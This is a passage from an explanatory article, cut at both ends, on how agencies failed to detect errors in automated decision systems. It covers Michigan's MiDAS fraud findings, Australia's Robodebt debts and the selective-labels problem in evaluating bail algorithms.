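Undelivered questionnaires therefore led to false fraud findings, and undelivered notices kept people from appealing them. The people MiDAS accused because they had not replied were the least likely to appeal, so the low appeal rate was not evidence that the findings were correct.

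Some claimants were partly at fault. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency and ignoring letters in her online account. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity from the lawsuit. In its decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw), the court noted that the agency had sent all four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices months or years before it took any money. The court did not decide whether those notices met constitutional standards. But whether a claimant ignored a letter or never received it makes no difference to the agency's knowledge of its own errors.

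State auditors reported in February 2016 that, in the appeals they decided, judges had affirmed only 8% of the misrepresentation findings, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency, according to the Associated Press (2017). A dismissal or a referral back does not necessarily settle whether the claimant was honest. Even if every finding that the judges did not affirm was wrong, and the same rate held for all 4,955 appeals, the bounds used for Medicare denials would put the share of all fraud findings that were wrong between 7% and 99%.

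The judges' written reasons were more useful than counts of their rulings. In April 2014 the judge in Kester's case blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and in July another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read the information on file. By reading a handful of these decisions, the agency could have identified the fault more than a year before August 2015, when Moffett-Massey turned off automatic fraud findings. She said she did this because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings violated federal regulations.

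### Re-examining every finding

Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a review of the old cases. The agency carried out the review itself, and Levin told FOX 17 that the Department of Labor had provided oversight (*State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). By November 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made automatically. It upheld 1,462 and reversed 20,965, or 93%. It then extended the review to the remaining unappealed findings, including those in which staff had taken part, and finished in August 2017.

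| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% |

The well-known 93% figure therefore applies only to the first batch. If the 40,195 cases include all of that batch, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

The reviewers asked whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. In its final account, the agency wrote that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The reversed findings were wrong about fraud, but some of these people may still have owed back the benefits they received.

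An earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Income spreading accounted for 72%. The Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of the reversals therefore show only that the agency lacked proof of fraud. In another 15%, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already had relevant information that had arrived after the original decision. The agency was also judging its own past work, which might have made it reluctant to admit mistakes.

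The agency reversed a smaller share of the findings that had gone to an investigator, but still almost half of them. One likely reason is that staff applied the same rules as the program, including the rule that counted a failure to respond as fraud. The cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the rest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human review.

A small random audit would have shown the agency that something was wrong. Since 85% of the automatic fraud findings failed review, an audit of 50 would have turned up about 42 bad ones. But it would have corrected only the errors in those 50 files. The agency had to re-examine all 62,784 files to clear everyone it had wrongly accused and never heard from.

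### The totals in circulation

Published accounts give several totals for the people or cases involved, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 20,000 | The 20,965 findings that the agency reversed in its first review |
| About 40,000 | Residents affected by the roughly 50,000 findings under review in early 2017, whether right or wrong |
| 53,633 | The total number of fraud cases in reports from December 2016 |
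| 60,000 | Fraud cases that Levin, citing a 2016 state audit, asked the agency to review |

The 40,000 figure comes from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), and the 53,633 from Michigan Public's *State review*. The agency's final count, which replaced both, covered 49,910 people, with 62,784 unappealed findings and 4,955 that had gone through appeals. Carr and Kohl both describe 40,000 people as wrongly accused, but the agency had used that figure for everyone under review. Kohl also applies the 93% error rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean at least 56,000 were wrong, but the agency reversed about 44,000.

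### The settlement

The agency set out to refund $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 on behalf of people from whom the state had wrongfully collected money. Michigan announced a $20 million settlement on 20 October 2022. The state's Court of Claims approved a first stage in January 2023, setting deadlines for claims and objections. Carr reports that the court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in late January 2024.

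### How typical the case is

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. The study attributes unlawful results to flawed data, poor design choices and inherent limits of the systems, any of which can distort a legal rule when an agency turns it into code. MiDAS failed for all three of these fairly ordinary reasons: it lacked records, treated a failure to respond as fraud, and could not assess intent.

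The dockets include only disputes that somebody took to court, so they cannot show whether the system's error rate was ordinary too. There may be no lawsuits because a system works well or because its victims never receive a notice.

Kohl writes that most states have since hired contractors whose software flags claims in a similar way, and that federal guidance now bars them from deciding claims without human review.

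## Australia's Robodebt: successful appeals that did not change the system

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government raised about 794,000 unlawful debts against some 526,000 people who had received welfare, according to Terry Carney, a law professor who heard some of the early appeals, in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). Many of the people accused of fraud in Michigan never saw a notice in time to appeal. Several hundred people in Australia did appeal and won, but the government kept using the method that had produced their debts.

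The Department of Human Services owned the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the welfare law behind it. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, sets out what went wrong, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses its findings.

### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services used tax records of annual wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread each person's annual wages evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

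Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her income across the whole year, as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so she properly received 13 × A$600 = A$7,800. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300, so the department bills her for the A$6,500 difference.

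Her annual income is correct to the dollar, and the whole debt comes from assuming she earned it evenly over the year. Michigan's income spreading made the same mistake over a quarter instead of a year. The method works for someone who earns the same wage all year, but Carney writes that the department's own data showed steady earnings for only 7% of its clients. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains on the policy site Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

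Averaging was sometimes lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department, staff seldom used it before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income had been regular. In a 2014 analysis, before Human Services dropped these safeguards, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have prompted someone to find out.

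In public, the department defended a different figure: about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, and the department rejected the label. Neither figure measured the scheme's accuracy, because the 80% counted false debts, like that of the woman in the example, as successes.

### From a debt letter to the tribunal

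A person who disputed a debt first asked the department for an internal review. If that failed, they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which has since been replaced. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that such a tribunal decides the case afresh in place of the original official, and that its decision is binding. Welfare cases started in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings were private and decisions unpublished, according to The Canberra Times. If the department lost there, it could appeal to the second tier, which would have made the case public.

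On 8 March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling, found no error of law and advised there were no grounds for appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, later accepted before the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, and the department did not appeal those rulings either.

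Each time, the department gave up one debt and kept the tribunal's reasoning out of public view. It did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings or its decision not to contest them. It then justified continuing with averaging by saying that tribunal members disagreed about it. Some of them might have agreed with Carney if the department had shown them his reasoning. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another adverse decision after being advised internally that the case would make the question of legality public.

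The Royal Commission doubted that the government chose not to appeal in order to spare welfare recipients a second round of litigation, which would have been a respectable reason. It also held that concern for one applicant was not enough to decide the matter when the legality of a whole programme was at stake. Similarly, the Federal Court said in a 2021 judgment quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or, if it disagreed, by appealing so that a court could decide.

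The government tried the same approach in court. When Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days. It cancelled the debt in May, as the hearing approached, which left the court nothing to decide. It also cancelled the debt of Deanna Amato, who sued in June. Carney explains that her case survived only because the government would not pay interest on money it had already collected from her.

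### How 424 rulings can be 0.05% of the debts

Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told Parliament that the Royal Commission had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times reports 431 such cases and 114 decisions that accepted averaging. The Royal Commission issued a corrected edition of its report four days after the first, which may explain the small difference. Carney's count of 220 rulings is probably narrower, since he describes them as findings that the scheme was illegal, and a tribunal member could reject a debt as unproven without finding the scheme illegal.

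Carney also estimates that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts. If each ruling concerned one debt, the figures are related as follows.

| Tribunal decisions | Number | Share of 794,000 debts |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of illegality, by Carney's count | 220 | 0.03% |
| Against averaging, as Shorten reported | 424 | 0.05% |
| Against averaging, as The Canberra Times reported | 431 | 0.05% |
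| For and against averaging, as The Canberra Times reported | 545 | 0.07% |

The 0.05% therefore matches the number of rulings against averaging. The department lost about four in five of the cases in which the tribunal took a position on the method, but more than 99.9% of the debts never reached the tribunal.

These appeals are almost useless for estimating how many debts were wrong. The bounds used for Medicare denials would put the wrongful share anywhere between 0.05% and 99.99%. But the reasons given in a ruling can apply to people who never appealed. If averaged tax data alone cannot prove what one claimant earned in a given fortnight, it cannot prove what any other claimant earned. A single well-argued ruling was therefore enough reason to check every debt based on averaging. The check might have shown that some of those people had been overpaid, but the department would have needed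 better evidence to bill them.

The 114 decisions in the department's favour are weaker evidence than they appear. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that they were made without considering the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) advise government agencies to monitor both the volume and the nature of challenges to automated decisions, since a high rate of challenges may point to a flawed system. Fewer than one debt in 1,000 reached the tribunal, so the volume would have misled Human Services, but the department would have found the fault by examining what the challenges were about.

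### Who knew, and when

A fault may persist because nobody told the people with authority to fix it, or because those people knew and did not act. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission found both in Robodebt.

| When | Who | Did the information arrive? | What the Royal Commission found |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2015 | Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Yes | A brief told him that averaging required new legislation. He did not ask why the later proposal contradicted it. |
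| March 2015 | The Cabinet committee that approved the scheme | No | The proposal did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. |
| 2017 | Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Yes | She received warnings about the scheme's fairness and legality and did nothing of substance. |
| 2017 | Alan Tudge, Minister for Human Services | In part | He responded to complaints by improving the process but did nothing about averaging itself. |
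| 2018 | Michael Keenan, Tudge's successor | In part | He knew that averaging could produce wrong debts, but officials told him that its legal basis was sound. |
| 2018 | Renée Leon, Campbell's successor | In part | Musolino, her chief lawyer, sent her one of Carney's rulings but told her that the department had made no error and that the scheme was lawful. |

The Cabinet committee lacked information that officials already had. Lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from the documents that went to ministers. Later in 2015 it ran a pilot with 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but according to an email, it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could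 not determine whether someone had told her the results in person or her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

The law firm Clayton Utz also advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permitted. Social Services paid the firm's bill but left the advice in draft, and nobody passed it to the minister or to Campbell, who by then headed the department.

Other warnings did arrive. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisor and then her director in 2016, and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. In July that year the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme in a conference paper, and Campbell received a summary the same evening. The consulting firm PwC had nearly finished a critical report by June 2017, but the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell decided the department should not receive it. Tudge knew by July 2017 that at least two people had died by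 suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a full review.

Carney's ruling falls between the two kinds of failure. Bundy's branch summarised it in a list of tribunal cases, and Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, had that list by 18 May 2017. But Bundy admitted she had never read the ruling itself, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission would have expected someone in Bundy's role to read it and work out what it meant for the other debts. Musolino was responsible for setting up a system to monitor the legal issues that tribunal decisions raised, and accepted that she had failed to.

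The two failures also reinforced each other, since people who disregarded a warning sometimes kept it from others. When the Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice and then sent it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Officials cited his report for years to defend the scheme, and ministers including Keenan relied on it.

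In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, who intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell, Morrison and Musolino, of corrupt conduct. Both adverse findings concern people who kept information from others. Failing to act on a warning can be a serious fault without being corrupt, so clearing someone of corruption does not settle whether they should have acted.

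### What a delay costs

Detection delay is the time between a system's first failures of a kind and the owner's learning of them. If the system makes decisions at a steady rate, then

people harmed = decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks of delay.

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a week and 5% are wrong, it harms 1,000 × 0.05 × 104 = 5,200 people during a two-year delay, and 50 more with each extra week. By the end of the fourth week, it would have harmed only about 200 people, and an owner who re-examined 100 randomly chosen decisions at that point would have a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong decision.

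That calculation assumes the owner fixes the fault the day it learns of it. An owner that finds out after 20 weeks and takes another 84 to act still harms 5,200 people. Most of Robodebt's harm came from the delay between learning of the fault and acting on it. The department began raising debts under the scheme in July 2015, and Carney's first ruling came 20 months later. The government did not announce an end to debts based solely on averaging until 19 November 2019, 32 months after that ruling.

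Robodebt grew in the meantime, from 220,439 reviews of welfare recipients under its first online version, before 2017, to 928,751 under the two versions that followed (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). About 81% of these reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Royal Commission's view, become apparent. Not every review ended in a debt, so this figure measures exposure to the scheme rather than harm.

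The length of the detection delay depends on whose knowledge counts as the owner's. Social Services had its lawyers' advice before the first debt, so by that measure there was no delay. In March 2019, Leon received a draft opinion from government lawyers that Masterton had a good chance of winning. Leon's department took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaging did not comply with the law. Leon had the Solicitor-General's opinion on 24 September, but the responsible minister learned of it only on 29 October, and Social Services only on 7 November.

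The government eventually cancelled the debts based wholly or partly on averaging and repaid what it had collected. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind.

### Carrying rulings back to the agency

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, identify first-tier tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers at both Services Australia and Social Services. It recommended that Social Services also have its own system for bringing significant decisions to its secretary, who heads the department. It wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier welfare decisions, so that a department could no longer keep a ruling private by accepting it. The Commission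 also asked for better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and for a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with powers to refer and escalate cases that raise wider issues. Carney believes the reforms will prevent another Robodebt, but he considers the tiny share of people who reached the tribunal an unsolved problem. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* warned that debt letters still gave people little information about how a debt had arisen.

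Agencies were slower to change their practices. In December 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on how four of them, including Services Australia, learned from tribunal cases. Only two, the workers' compensation agency and the disability insurance agency, had an agency-wide approach, and neither had published it. Some agencies left tribunal cases mainly to their in-house lawyers, and they learned least from cases they settled before a ruling. The Ombudsman recommended that every agency report to its senior executives each quarter on the themes of tribunal decisions and settlements, and on how often the tribunal overturned the agency's decisions.

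The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that by March 2026 the government had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Its statement does not cover the recommendations on tribunal rulings.

Social Services has already had to decide whether to follow a ruling it disliked. In August 2024 the old tribunal decided a case about income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights, and cast doubt on how the department was recalculating debts. Two months later the department announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. This time it disclosed the disagreement publicly, so the people affected could at least find out about the ruling.

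## Bail decisions: outcomes unknown for everyone detained

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court if released. The court eventually finds out, but only if the judge releases the defendant.

Wrongful detentions are harder to find than wrongful insurance denials, fraud findings or welfare debts because no file shows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Auditors could reopen the insurance, fraud and welfare cases and often work out from the evidence what the right decision had been.

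### Selective labels

In machine learning, the true outcome of a case is its label. Labels are selective when the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail as an example. For each defendant, let

- X = the information recorded in the data, such as age, charge and criminal record
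- D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if the judge detains them
- Y = 1 if the defendant would fail to appear in court if released and 0 if they would return.

Every defendant has a value of Y, but the data contain it only for those who were released (D = 1). As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of failing to appear among people with record X whom a judge chose to release. The court needs P(Y = 1 | X), the probability for everyone with that record. The two are equal only if released and detained people with the same record would fail to appear at the same rate.

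Detained defendants may not behave like released defendants with the same records, because judges see things that the data lack. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose 200 young men have identical records and 100 have a gang tattoo. Judges release only the 100 without one, and 10 of those fail to appear. A model trained on these outcomes gives all 200 men a 10% risk, and a test on the released men confirms that figure. But if half of the tattooed men would have failed to appear, the true rate for the whole group is 30%.

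Selective labels also hide the mistake of detaining someone who would have returned to court. The court has a record only of the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then fails to appear. If a court tracks only failures to appear, its figures will improve when judges detain more people, and it could reduce the number to zero by detaining everyone.

### What the known outcomes can establish

Suppose the judges in one court decide 1,000 cases. They release 700 defendants, of whom 70 fail to appear. If *q* is the unknown share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear, then the failure rate with everyone released would have been

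0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × *q*.

Since *q* can be anything from 0% to 100%, the rate is between 7% and 37%. The range is as wide as the share of cases with unknown outcomes, no matter how many cases there are. The same is true of the insurance denials that nobody appealed.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than the judges. Suppose an algorithm agrees with them on 800 of the 1,000 defendants. Of the other 200, it would detain 100 whom the judges released, 40 of whom failed to appear, and release 100 whom the judges detained. The extra detentions would reduce failures from 70 to 30. The extra releases would add between 0 and 100 failures, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 130.

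This uncertainty comes only from the people whom the judges detained and the algorithm would release. If the algorithm only added detentions, the court could calculate how many failures it would prevent. Kleinberg and colleagues built much of their analysis on this asymmetry.

### Imputation and reweighting

An analyst can replace the range with a single estimate by assuming that everything relevant is recorded. Under that assumption, detained people would, if released, have returned to court at the same rate as released people with the same recorded information.

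Divide the 1,000 defendants into 600 who have never missed a court date and 400 who have.

| Earlier missed court date | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear | Detained | Estimated failures among the detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 600 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 100 | 4 |
| Yes | 400 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 200 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70 (10%) | 300 | 54 |

Imputation assigns the detained people in each row the failure rate of that row's released people. Adding the 54 failures estimated this way to the 70 observed among released people gives 124 failures among all 1,000 people, or 12.4%. Reweighting produces the same figure by giving each released person extra weight to represent the detained people in their row. Each released person counts as 600/500 = 1.2 people in the first row and 400/200 = 2 in the second, so the estimated total is 20 × 1.2 + 50 × 2 = 124 failures.

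Each released defendant is weighted by one divided by their probability of release, so the method requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there is no one of that kind to reweight, and a model can only extrapolate from other defendants.

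One proposed method treats experts' decisions as correct wherever the experts almost always agree. If people with a certain record have less than a 5% chance of release, the analyst records each detained person among them as someone who would have failed to appear. Researchers tested the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was known only if staff chose to investigate. It made little difference with the real data, partly because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to reject. It helped in a partly simulated version, which was designed so that the experts were right. The method can stop a model from making bad predictions about cases that experts understand well. But it can't help a court find wrongful detentions, because it assumes that the most consistent detentions are correct.

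### Contraction

Contraction, the method Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It works only if courts assign cases to judges as if at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

1. Find the most lenient judge, whose caseload has the fewest missing outcomes.
2. Use the algorithm to rank the people this judge released from the highest predicted risk to the lowest.
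3. Move people from "released" to "detained", starting with the riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures to appear among those still released. Every one of these outcomes is known, because the lenient judge really did release these people.
5. Compare that count with the stricter judge's own failures, as a share of each caseload.

Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 120 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. The algorithm then selects the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, and 45 of those 100 had failed to appear. Detaining them would leave 800 people released and 75 failures, 25 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate.

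Random assignment also narrows the earlier bounds. Based on the strict judge's caseload alone, the failure rate if everyone were released would be between 10% and 30%. The lenient judge's caseload gives a range of 12% to 22%. If both judges see the same mix of people, the narrower range applies to both caseloads.

Contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also tests the judge and the algorithm together, since the judge has already detained 100 people before the algorithm ranks the rest. If that judge is unusually good at spotting risks that the data don't record, the algorithm may look better than it is.

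### The New York simulations

Kleinberg and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Of 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision, they set aside about 203,000 for a final check and analyzed the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Without assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the failure rate if judges had released everyone could have been anywhere from about 11% to 38%.

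They trained a model on the released defendants in 80% of the working data and tested it on the other 20%. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted that 62.6% would fail to appear. Judges released 48.5% of that group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

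Judges might have known how risky these people were and still thought jail too harsh. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month, and who therefore appeared to see a similar mix of defendants. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency, and the most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. If stricter judges differed only in being less willing to take risks, the additional people they detained should have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

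Stricter judges' additional detentions came from the whole range of predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions within the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The contraction method estimates how much worse outcomes were as a result.

| Judges compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra detention | Fall in failures to appear | Fall if the algorithm chose the same number of extra detentions | Extra detention the algorithm needed for the judges' result |
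|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

These results use only known outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm makes every decision, including releasing people whom judges detained. They imputed those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. When the algorithm released as many people as the judges did, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. When it matched the judges' failure rate instead, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4%.

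To test how much the results depended on imputation, the researchers assumed that everyone whom even the most lenient fifth of judges would have detained would have failed to appear if released. Under this assumption, the simulated reduction in failures to appear was about 14%, or 58.3% of the original estimate, and the reduction in detention was about 19%, or 44.2% of the original estimate. Much of the benefit remained because most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and those outcomes are known. The check still relies on random assignment of cases to judges, since it uses the lenient judges' release rates to decide how many missing outcomes to treat as failures.

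### Unrecorded information and other aims

Judges meet the defendant, hear about all the charges and may know things about the person that aren't recorded in any database. If they use this information well, the simulations overstate the algorithm's advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in several ways. A model trained only on the most lenient judges' releases accurately predicted outcomes for the people stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had been especially good at using unrecorded information, the people they released would have failed less often than people with the same records whom stricter judges released, and the model would have underestimated the stricter judges' failure rates. In another test, they trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded information, then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release.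 The simulated releases had much better results than the judges' actual decisions, so whatever made the judges depart from their usual pattern seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

These are good reasons to doubt that judges' private information explains the whole gain. They are weaker evidence about people whom every judge detained, because those people have no outcomes to check.

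Judges may also care about violent crime and racial disparities, and an algorithm that reduces missed court dates could worsen either. In the simulation, a model trained only to predict failure to appear reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery among released defendants by 13.3% while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of the jail population under the model, compared with 88.9% under the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues report that a suitably designed version could reduce both that share and crime.

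Those checks cover only measured aims. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law restricts what judges may consider, and they warn against applying their argument to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even for bail, their simulations assume that judges always follow the algorithm, so a court that adopted it might not get the simulated results.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

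*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) examines what happens when real judges receive a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge this recommendation in randomly selected hearings.

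The outcome of interest is what a defendant would do if released on a signature bond. This is unknown for everyone required to post cash bail, even those who paid and were released, because the money may have changed their behaviour.

Neither the judge's error rate with the PSA nor the error rate without it can be calculated. The difference between them can be. Count an error whenever the judge accepts a signature bond from someone who then fails to appear, or requires cash bail from someone who would have returned anyway. Let *F* be the share of all defendants who received a signature bond and failed, *C* the share who had to post cash bail, and *m* the unknown share who would fail if everyone received a signature bond. The cash bail group then contains *m* − *F* people who would have failed, so *C* − (*m* − *F*) would have returned. The total error rate is

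*F* + *C* − (*m* − *F*) = 2*F* + *C* − *m*.

Random assignment makes *m* the same, apart from chance, in hearings with and without the PSA, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it. Suppose the judge requires cash bail from 300 of 1,000 defendants without the PSA, and 70 of the others fail to appear. With the PSA, the numbers are 280 and 75. The change is 2 × 5 − 20 = −10, or 10 fewer errors per 1,000 defendants, whatever the value of *m*.

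*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on the study, extends this to errors of unequal weight. If needlessly requiring cash bail counts *w* times as much as a failure to appear, the change in the weighted total of errors is (1 + *w*) times the change in *F* plus *w* times the change in *C*. A court could therefore calculate this from two figures it already has, but it would have to state how bad it considers a needless demand for bail relative to a failure to appear.

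The method works only if defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change their behaviour. It also compares the two ways of deciding without establishing how often either is wrong.

In the interim data, which cover 1,891 hearings, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of hearings where the judge did not see it and 24.5% where the judge did. The judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would perform if it made the decisions alone, which the trial did not test. They could calculate only bounds, for the same reason as with the hypothetical algorithm above. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the width of the simplest bound is twice the share of cases in which the judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. That share was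 9.4% in the hearings without the PSA, so the range is 18.8 percentage points wide. Combining both groups of hearings narrows the range, and the narrower range shows that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge about failures to appear and new violent crime.

This result conflicts less with the New York simulations than it seems to. The PSA is a simple score, while the New York model was trained on the outcomes of more than 300,000 released defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also held the detention rate constant and asked who should be detained, whereas the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of hearings and the judge required it in about 25%. When most people would return anyway and every needless demand for bail counts as an error, a harsher rule will usually make more errors even if it ranks people well. A court might get better results by using the same scores with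 a more lenient threshold, but the trial's overall comparison doesn't test that.

### Bounds and transfers to other places

Bounds on the failure rate can sometimes settle a decision without an estimate of how detained people would have behaved. Suppose judges release 90% of the people with a certain record, and 5% of those released fail to appear. Even if everyone detained would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group would be 14.5%. A rule that detains the whole group would therefore be wrong about at least 85.5% of them.

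Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this kind of reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They measure fairness by how close two groups are in the share of people who receive each decision. They derive a test for whether the current algorithm could be the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness, without assuming anything about how judges chose whom to release. If the algorithm fails the test, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in US employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. They are still developing applications to real data.

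A court that adopts a model from elsewhere has a further problem, because its defendants may differ from those in the original data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine two corrections. For bail, each known outcome from the original county would receive the weight

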